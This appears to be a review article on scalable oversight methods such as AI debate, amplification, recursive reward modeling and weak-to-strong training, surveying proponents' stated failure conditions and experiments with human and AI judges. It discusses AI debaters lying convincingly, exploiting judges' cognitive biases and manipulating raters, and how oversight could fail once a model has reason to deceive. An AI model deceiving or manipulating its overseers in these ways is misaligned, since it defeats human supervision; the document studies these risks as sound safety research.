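# Failure conditions for scalable oversight named in advance by its proponents

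## The oversight methods and what counts as a failure condition

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, and the term also covers the methods that use AI help to solve it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three such methods in 2018 (debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling), and a team at OpenAI added weak-to-strong training in 2023.

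These researchers also wrote down what could make their methods fail. In 2018 nobody could test the methods decisively, because no AI system broadly outperformed the people who would have to supervise it. The first trials used toy puzzles and pictures of handwritten digits. Stating failure conditions in advance partly makes up for this, because it settles what would count as failure before anyone has seen a result and has a reason to reinterpret it.

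### Where human ratings stop working

Developers train most AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model merely to sound truthful.

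Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip using a robot's unfamiliar controls, but most people can recognise a good one. In the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the rater to see. The rater then needs someone to point them out, and that criticism may itself be wrong in a way that someone else must point out.

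*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Real-world results can arrive too slowly to help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a choice between two designs for a public transit system, where each new data point on long-term performance takes ten years to arrive. If an AI is instead strongly optimized for a quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, it may learn to manipulate the users who give the scores.

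### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei all worked at OpenAI when they proposed debate. Their game has five rules:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
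5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

The two agents can be copies of one model that plays against itself, which is how AI systems learned to play Go at a superhuman level. People don't have to judge every game, because a model that predicts their verdicts can judge most of them. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2.

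Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which would bring the judge over to her side. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Because the judge's verdict can change in this way, the debate ends when one agent resigns, expecting that no further statement will change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels certain.

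Neither agent lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the summer temperatures. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and an agent that leaves its line of argument loses. For example, if Alice proposed Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. The hope is that two strong agents will each attack the other's weakest point, so that one short path is evidence about the whole tree. The 2018 paper supports this with a theorem that a judge with limited computing power could, under optimal play, settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class. The paper calls the theorem an analogy and leaves the performance of human judges to experiment.

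Debate experiments usually change the original game in two ways. The original rules don't require anyone to lie, but experimenters mostly assign one debater the wrong answer, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. Experimenters also needed debaters with an advantage over the judge, which few models had at the time, so Irving and colleagues suggested creating one by letting the debaters see a text or image that the judge cannot. This information gap stands in for the capability gap that debate is meant to bridge. It may be a poor substitute, because a judge who hasn't seen a document can still understand a quotation from it, but may not understand an argument that depends on a concept they lack.

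### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, also writing from OpenAI, build their method around a person answering questions instead of a contest. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and writes a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of the current AI answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question, and the researchers train the AI to give that answer without the intermediate steps. In the next round, the person works with copies of the slightly better AI and can manage slightly harder questions.

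At the start the AI answers at random, so it doesn't help the person and learns only what the person could answer alone. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this model generates most of the training data. Hubinger (2020) writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that if training were perfect, the AI would end up imitating a massive tree of people who consult one another.

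To compare the transit designs, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person applies their values when combining the answers, for instance in deciding how much disruption to accept for a cheaper line. Christiano and colleagues do not require the splitting to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one copy, their joint answer is still a useful training signal.

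Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to ratings. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A user first trains an agent with a reward model learned from the user's feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, rating a fantasy novel written by an agent would normally require reading the whole book. An assistant can instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel. With every step, the user does a smaller share of the work and is less likely to notice an assistant's mistake. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors in one agent grow into larger errors in the next.

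### Weak-to-strong training

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all try to improve the human judgment that the AI learns from. In weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead accept poor supervision and rely on the strong model to generalise beyond it. They reason that a model able to write complicated code should already represent internally whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only has to bring that out. For this reason they describe their approach as a complement to scalable oversight.

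Their experiment puts a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They train the small model on correct answers and let it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then train a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

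If the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the large model reaches 75 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. With plain training on language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap.

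### Sandwiching and consultancy

Testing any of these methods requires someone who knows the right answer, but the methods are meant for situations where nobody does. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In her "sandwiching" design, people less capable than the model at some task try to get reliable work out of it, and experts more capable than the model check how well they did. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a programming model, with professional engineers marking the result. In the comments under the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version in which the experts contribute nothing to training.

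Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. The oversight method was simply to have participants chat with an unreliable AI assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. On specialised exam questions, participants scored 57 percent alone and 75 percent with the assistant, while the model's best result alone was 66 percent. On questions about a short story, with five minutes to answer, participants scored 49 percent alone and 77 percent with the assistant, while the model's best result alone was 67 percent.

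The gains are large, but the study's design contributed to them. The team excluded two of its ten participants because they outscored the model without its help. Sandwiching requires this, but it also removes people whom the assistant might not have helped. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a superhuman system would not. When the group's combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19 percent of the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that chatting with a model would not suffice for high-stakes use.

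Debate experiments also need a comparison that shows what the second debater adds. Michael and colleagues, most of them at New York University, introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single expert argues for one of two answers without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50 percent. They call this a worst-case variant of RLHF. A model trained with ordinary RLHF may well be right more than half of the time, so debate's advantage over consultancy can overstate its advantage over current practice.

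Later studies made stricter comparisons. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) added "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate cases for both answers side by side. Any advantage debate has over this baseline must come from the debaters' rebuttals. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) recorded each judge's opinion before any argument began, to separate the debate's effect from the judge's prior belief.

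### Four kinds of failure condition

A failure condition is something a method's proponents said, before the test, would make the method fail or stop scaling. Proponents have stated these conditions in four forms.

One kind of failure condition is that a claim the method depends on is false. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is false for some class of questions, debate rewards lying on those questions, and more training makes the debaters better at it. Amplification requires that people can coordinate several copies of an AI to outperform one copy. Recursive reward modeling requires evaluation to be easier than production. Leike and colleagues call this an assumption, but their method depends on it just as debate depends on the claim about lying.

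Other failure conditions are worries, or possible failures that the proponents could not rule out. Irving and colleagues list ten under the heading "Reasons to worry", beginning with "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" They suggest possible remedies for that one, such as a majority vote among several judges. Bowman ended a 2023 talk on debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, with two more worries. He asked whether the simplest argument for an answer might be too complex for any judge, and whether human judging has blind spots that training cannot remove.

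The assumptions that proponents list are about the larger plan a method is part of. Burns and colleagues list six in an appendix. One of them, "Moderately superhuman models are sufficient to solve alignment," could be false even if weak-to-strong training worked perfectly. The team did not regard the six as valid by default and wanted researchers to check them or make them true.

A disanalogy is a way an experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues note that many of their test tasks had probably appeared, in some form, in the text the large models were first trained on. Bringing out such knowledge may be easier than bringing out abilities that no human text records, and they warn that this "could cause our results to be overly optimistic." Such a disanalogy weakens a good result much more than a bad one, because favorable test conditions can't explain a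 failure.

### How much a stated condition is worth

Five questions help determine whether a condition can count against a method. One is whether the condition is specific. "Will humans understand the debates?" is too vague, because almost any disappointing result could fit it. Irving and colleagues were much more specific when they wrote that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate.

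It also matters whether a failure condition can be measured. An experimenter can easily measure how much a judge's opinion swings by asking for it after every statement. Other failures would stay partly hidden. According to the same paper, nobody may notice that an agent should have admitted ignorance if its opponent fails to show it.

Failure conditions also differ in whether the proponent named a threshold or a date. Irving and colleagues believed that above some level of judging ability, debate is practically limited only by the AI's capacity, but they did not say where that level lies, and they gave no accuracy figure or deadline for any of their ten worries. In one case, Burns and colleagues gave a number, suggesting that the gap to bridge might be at most "(say) 4 OOMs of effective compute", which is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten thousand.

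An experiment can test an oversight method without testing its failure condition. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues successfully trained models by amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, but a hand-written program split up the puzzles. They acknowledged that the result did not show whether people can split up real tasks, which amplification depends on.

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. After seeing this result, they suggested that the model was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompts. Either explanation may be right, but they could have offered both even if debate did not work. Telling these possibilities apart requires repeating the experiment with stronger debaters, which several teams have since done.

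## Debate: whether human judges can tell truth from a convincing falsehood

Stronger debaters improve a debate's outcome only if the judge sides with the truth more often than with a convincing lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they called it an empirical question whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hoped that training would lead to an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither can gain by changing its strategy.

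Irving and colleagues took their own evidence with people from an informal game. Two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One of them has to lie about which animal it shows, and each may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could accept this for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

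### What could go wrong with the judge

One worry about debate is that people believe whatever they want to hear. Suppose an agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. The opponent's rebuttal may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not, and the debate follows only one line of argument. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the underlying tendency to evaluate an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic.

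Even an unprejudiced judge might fail to follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The debate narrows until the agents disagree about one inference. The judge may not know what a "free functor" or a "left adjoint" is, but can still see that the free functor is unique if free functors are the left adjoints of something unique and left adjoints are unique. Alice cannot then dispute another step, because her case depends on her claim about where the first mistake is.

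Irving and colleagues asked whether a debating agent could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and whether a judge who can check every step of a hundred-statement debate might still lose track of the whole argument.

Some honest answers may need concepts that the judge lacks. If a concept is formal, the judge can check the steps mechanically, but people often reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalize. Other answers depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, while a debate examines only one. A debater can instead summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it works otherwise. A debater who needs probability theory to weigh the evidence must first convince the judge that the theory is sound.

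Irving and colleagues left open whether people reach the threshold of judging ability that debate needs. Besides the majority vote, they suggested several remedies in case people do not:

- Developers could give more weight to better judges. Psychologists had partly predicted belief bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Different instructions might help, since people can score higher on science tests when the wording orients them around knowledge rather than belief. Studies disagreed about whether time pressure affects belief bias.
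- Teaching or practice might make people better judges.
- If people judge some questions well and others badly, it may be enough to know which are which.

The agents will also learn to influence the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues thought this would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if they are easier to amplify.

"AI Safety via Debate" treats some failures as more serious than others. The judge's instructions should reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against its opponent. In the paper's example debate about where to go on vacation, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to show an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. A debate that ends in honest ignorance because the question is too hard for the judge does no harm, but one that ends with an agent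 misleading the judge "could be disastrous". Experiments should therefore record how confident judges were in their wrong answers, as well as how often they were wrong.

### What Irving and Askell asked for in 2019

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) turned these worries into a research program. It describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out could end up with unbiased answers, but one who gladly accepts whatever supports the bias could end up with answers more biased than before, because the agents would learn to supply that support. Debate would therefore do harm below the threshold. Irving and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition". The region between harm and benefit might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many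 of them.

Since the AI of 2019 could not debate in natural language, Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge, and asking whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. They asked about the winning strategy because, if experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because the liars lacked practice. They also wanted tasks with a known true answer and a plausible false one, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts that the judge can check.

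They put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How well do people judge debates without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does a person's judging ability carry over from one subject to another?
4. Does training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Would restricting the style of debate, for example to calm factual statements, make judging easier?
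7. Do groups judge better than individuals?

Irving and Askell had already seen one way a judge can fail, in an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

### Reading comprehension, with and without the text

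The first sizeable tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with supporting quotations. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the two arguments.

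About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried readers and people who read the whole story. On these questions, judges scored 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations and 71.7 percent with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped but adding arguments did not. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although correct answers did not have longer arguments than wrong ones. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some because they found them too misleading.

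Parrish and her colleagues suggested that the writers had argued independently and that debate might require them to answer one another. They tested this the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers produced rebuttals to the existing arguments. The judges, the better-performing half of a pool of 32, had five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds and could abstain.

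| What the judge saw | Rule for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | Unless 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, plus arguments and rebuttals | Unless 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | Unless 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus arguments and rebuttals | Unless 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

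None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the looser rule, however, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong, the kind of failure Irving and colleagues feared. Poor writing is not an obvious explanation, because two raters gave the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10.

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their debaters were mostly undergraduates from the New York University debate team. Each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy over 154 debates and 74 percent over 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Because some of the questions were flawed, the researchers estimated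 that no judge could do better than about 92.5 percent. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

The researchers then reviewed the debates that judges got wrong, allowing more than one cause for each. In 46 percent, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38 percent, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Better debaters might remove the first cause, but the other two depend on the judge. When judges were at least 95 percent confident, they were right only 88 percent of the time. The comparison with consultancy also has a design weakness, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, after the group of participants had changed. The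 team checked its results with partial controls.

### Why a hidden text favors debate

Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, and with a few good quotations they were right about three times in four before reading any argument. In 91 percent of Michael's debates, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent before the debaters wrote anything. When a judge knows nothing, almost any accurate information raises accuracy, and these judges could get it only from the debaters.

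The quotations were also guaranteed to be genuine. An agent could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one, and the opponent could answer with another passage. The pixel in the single-pixel game is likewise evidence that an agent cannot invent. But many questions that people would want to ask a superhuman AI have no text that settles them.

The judge of a debate about an invented story has no prior belief for the honest debater to overcome, so the design does not test belief bias, the first worry on the 2018 list. Michael and colleagues stated this limitation. The design also provides little evidence about the worry over missing concepts, because the judge lacks only facts.

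Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recommend comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published test with human judges where any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant.

### Judges with opinions of their own

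Later experimenters recruited judges who already had a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 because people hold strong, opposed beliefs about it but experts have established the facts. They selected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Debates between AI systems made their human judges more accurate, though Carro and colleagues note that the gains were smaller than in their own experiment, where judges started out less accurate.

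Carro and colleagues published that experiment, which used 507 human judges and no hidden text, in October 2026. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules (mirror images of those found in living things), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Judges in the consultancy group questioned a single copy instead of reading a debate.

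| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote in a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

This is the best evidence so far that debate can correct a person's mistaken belief, but the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so some of the rise may be a drift back toward chance. It is safer to compare final accuracy, which was 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy. Judges were still wrong on more than four questions in ten after debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements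 themselves and did not have experts in the fields verify them.

The researchers tested two of the remedies from 2018, majority voting and giving some judges more weight, by calculating the votes in the table afterwards from individual answers. Both did well. Discussion among the participants did not improve on the debate's result, and accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 percent. The suggestion to find out which verdicts deserve trust worked only in part. Among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, 75 percent were right, but only 28 percent of the judges were that confident.

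Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same material, and debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the AI judges probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The human result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI can replace the human judge.

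Recchia and colleagues studied a different prior belief, that the AI is usually right. In their main experiment, 106 participants answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75 percent of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were correct 73 percent of the time with this help and 74 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support.

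This was not a debate, and an opponent might have pointed out the contradiction that the participants missed. In an earlier experiment by the same team that was closer to a debate, some of the 192 participants received a short AI-written argument for each answer, in addition to a chat with GPT-3.5. They scored 73 percent, no better than the 75 percent that the model scored alone.

Judges may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches with a persuasive trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchors the judge's later thinking. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used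 them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift happened whether that side was right or wrong. No single trick had a statistically significant effect on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so they measured tricks that already showed signs of working. This is a fair choice, because an AI trained to win would also look for such tricks. A more serious problem is that they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to expose the trick, which is how the opponent wins in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Judges who spotted which side was using a trick chose that side 48 percent of the time, against 63 percent for the other judges, which suggests that exposure might help, but only 30 percent of the judges spotted it unaided.

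Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with two stories for each order, so differences between the stories may account for part of this gap. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues had anticipated that speaking first might be an advantage, and suggested simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed.

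### How proponents and critics read the results

Proponents have mostly put null results down to the conditions of the test. Parrish and colleagues wrote that their first result was not strong evidence against debate in general. When adding rebuttals, as they had suggested, also failed to help, they wrote that debate might still be useful for highly technical subjects. Michael and colleagues attributed the null result with GPT-4 to weak debaters or weak prompting.

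Michael and colleagues found that when skilled people replaced GPT-4 as the expert, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy. They took this as evidence that debate gets better as debaters improve while consultancy gets worse. The trend matches the theory, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result. Liars may also improve faster than honest debaters, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that there could be a stronger dishonest strategy their students had not found.

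Critics question whether human judges are good enough for debate's central claim to hold. Liu and colleagues argue that if people's errors are systematic, agents that exploit those errors gain an advantage, and winning a debate becomes weaker evidence of being right. They still call debate "not a hopeless endeavor" and propose checklists that make judges assess the evidence before deciding. Recchia and colleagues likewise say that their null results apply to the simple methods they tried. Their main objection is to how researchers measure success. They reanalyzed the chat transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment and found that, on the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly. This fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy would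 outperform both the person and the model alone without any real oversight, but it would stop working once the model had a reason to deceive.

The threshold model makes this dispute hard to settle. A null result could mean that the judges were below the threshold, that the debaters were too weak, or that the format was wrong, and nobody has said in advance how good a judge must be. A result would count clearly against the central claim if practiced liars regularly beat practiced honest debaters who were free to answer them, in front of judges the proponents had accepted beforehand as good enough. None of these experiments meets that description. Irving still treated the judge as an open problem in August 2025, in a list of cognitive science research topics he published for a UK AI Security Institute program.

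### Moral questions

In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggested choosing a subject on which people give biased answers without help, and measuring how the bias changes as the debate gets longer. None of the experiments above did this. Their subjects were science fiction, detective stories, COVID-19, technology, law, surgery and Lojban, and the claims about COVID-19 concerned controversial matters of fact. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might behave differently on political or ethical questions.

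Carro and colleagues explain why researchers avoid subjective questions in debate experiments. The subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can measure whether a debate changed someone's mind but not whether the change was an improvement. Carro and colleagues know of one debate experiment on subjective questions, their own from 2025, which measured how persuasive AI debaters were when they argued for or against their own beliefs.

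Irving and Askell had proposed a way around this in 2019. In an earlier field experiment, economists sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, giving otherwise identical résumés either typically White or typically African American names, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggested asking judges whether to call back an applicant, then adding a few steps of debate, in which an argument based on the name might come across as obviously racist. Researchers can score this test without knowing which applicant deserves the job, because most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

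## Debate: whether a judge much weaker than the debaters still gains

Debate is meant for judges much weaker than the debaters, so it matters what happens as the gap grows. Irving and colleagues made two relevant admissions in 2018.

One condition Irving and colleagues named was that the debaters must be "approximately matched in strength". If one debater is too strong, it may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. They thought a match was easy to arrange, because one model can play both sides. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. This would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But two equal copies can still both be much stronger than the judge.

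They also admitted that their experiments did not test that gap in ability. They gave the debaters information the judge lacked, which in their words replaced "thinks better" with "knows more".

### Four or six pixels of a digit

Their experiment with an AI judge used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained the judge, a small image-recognition network, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its strokes.
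2. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, which the judge could not see. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one.
3. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel of the strokes, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixel to show but could not fake it.
4. The judge scored the digits from the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

The debaters chose each move with a search algorithm that played out 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge to evaluate them. They did not learn from one game to the next.

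| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one digit accounts for 25.5 points of the 37-point gain with four pixels, and for about half of the gain with six. Without that rule, the judge may pick any of the ten digits and the liar wins whenever the pick is wrong, so the honest debater needs pixels that rule out nine wrong digits. If the image is a 4 and the liar has committed to a 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that separate a 4 from a 9. The experiment played each image against all nine possible lies and counted a loss if any of them succeeded, so the rule was not a concession to the honest side. The commitment rule resembles the one in the vacation debate, where an agent who switches to Hawaii loses.

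The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily pass for an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels on the strokes. Under that rule, an honest debater could not refute a false claim of 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment showed that a judge can gain much more from a few well-chosen facts, even when an opponent chooses half of them, than from a few random ones. It could not show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability, because the judge lacked only pixels. The four-pixel judge gained more than the six-pixel judge, but it was weaker only in that it saw fewer pixels. The debaters also used no language, so they could not mislead the judge with an argument.

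### AI judges with and without a hidden text

By 2024, researchers could use a strong language model as the debater and a weaker one as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest such test at Google DeepMind, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. In three sets, the debaters saw an article that the judge could not. Five sets had no article and covered mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and college or graduate-level knowledge. In the last set, the debaters and the judge saw the same images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

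When only the debaters could read the article, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did not. All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

Without an article, the results on the five text-only sets were mixed:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
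- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped a little or not at all. Leaving out Gemma 7B is reasonable if the aim is to find where debate can work. However, Gemma 7B was also the weakest judge, and debate is meant to help judges much weaker than the debaters.

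Debate beat consultancy on every type of task and was better at exposing a strong model's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the debater or consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges tended to accept that answer, right or wrong, when no opponent argued against it. An opponent led them to reject wrong answers far more often, but also to reject more right ones.

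Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mainly on the tasks with an article. An earlier paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had found a larger effect on a single reading-comprehension dataset. It recommends using a hidden text to test debate with models up to GPT-4. In its survey of human judges, 81 percent of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding, and a debate about a mathematics problem has no such quotations.

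Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would show judges doing significantly better with debate than when answering alone, or even as well as judges who had the article, and that they saw neither. They remained optimistic for two reasons. Developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates, so some training in judging might help. The study also gave its debaters no further training, whereas the 2018 proposal would train them on the judge's verdicts. Both reasons are plausible, and experiments could test them.

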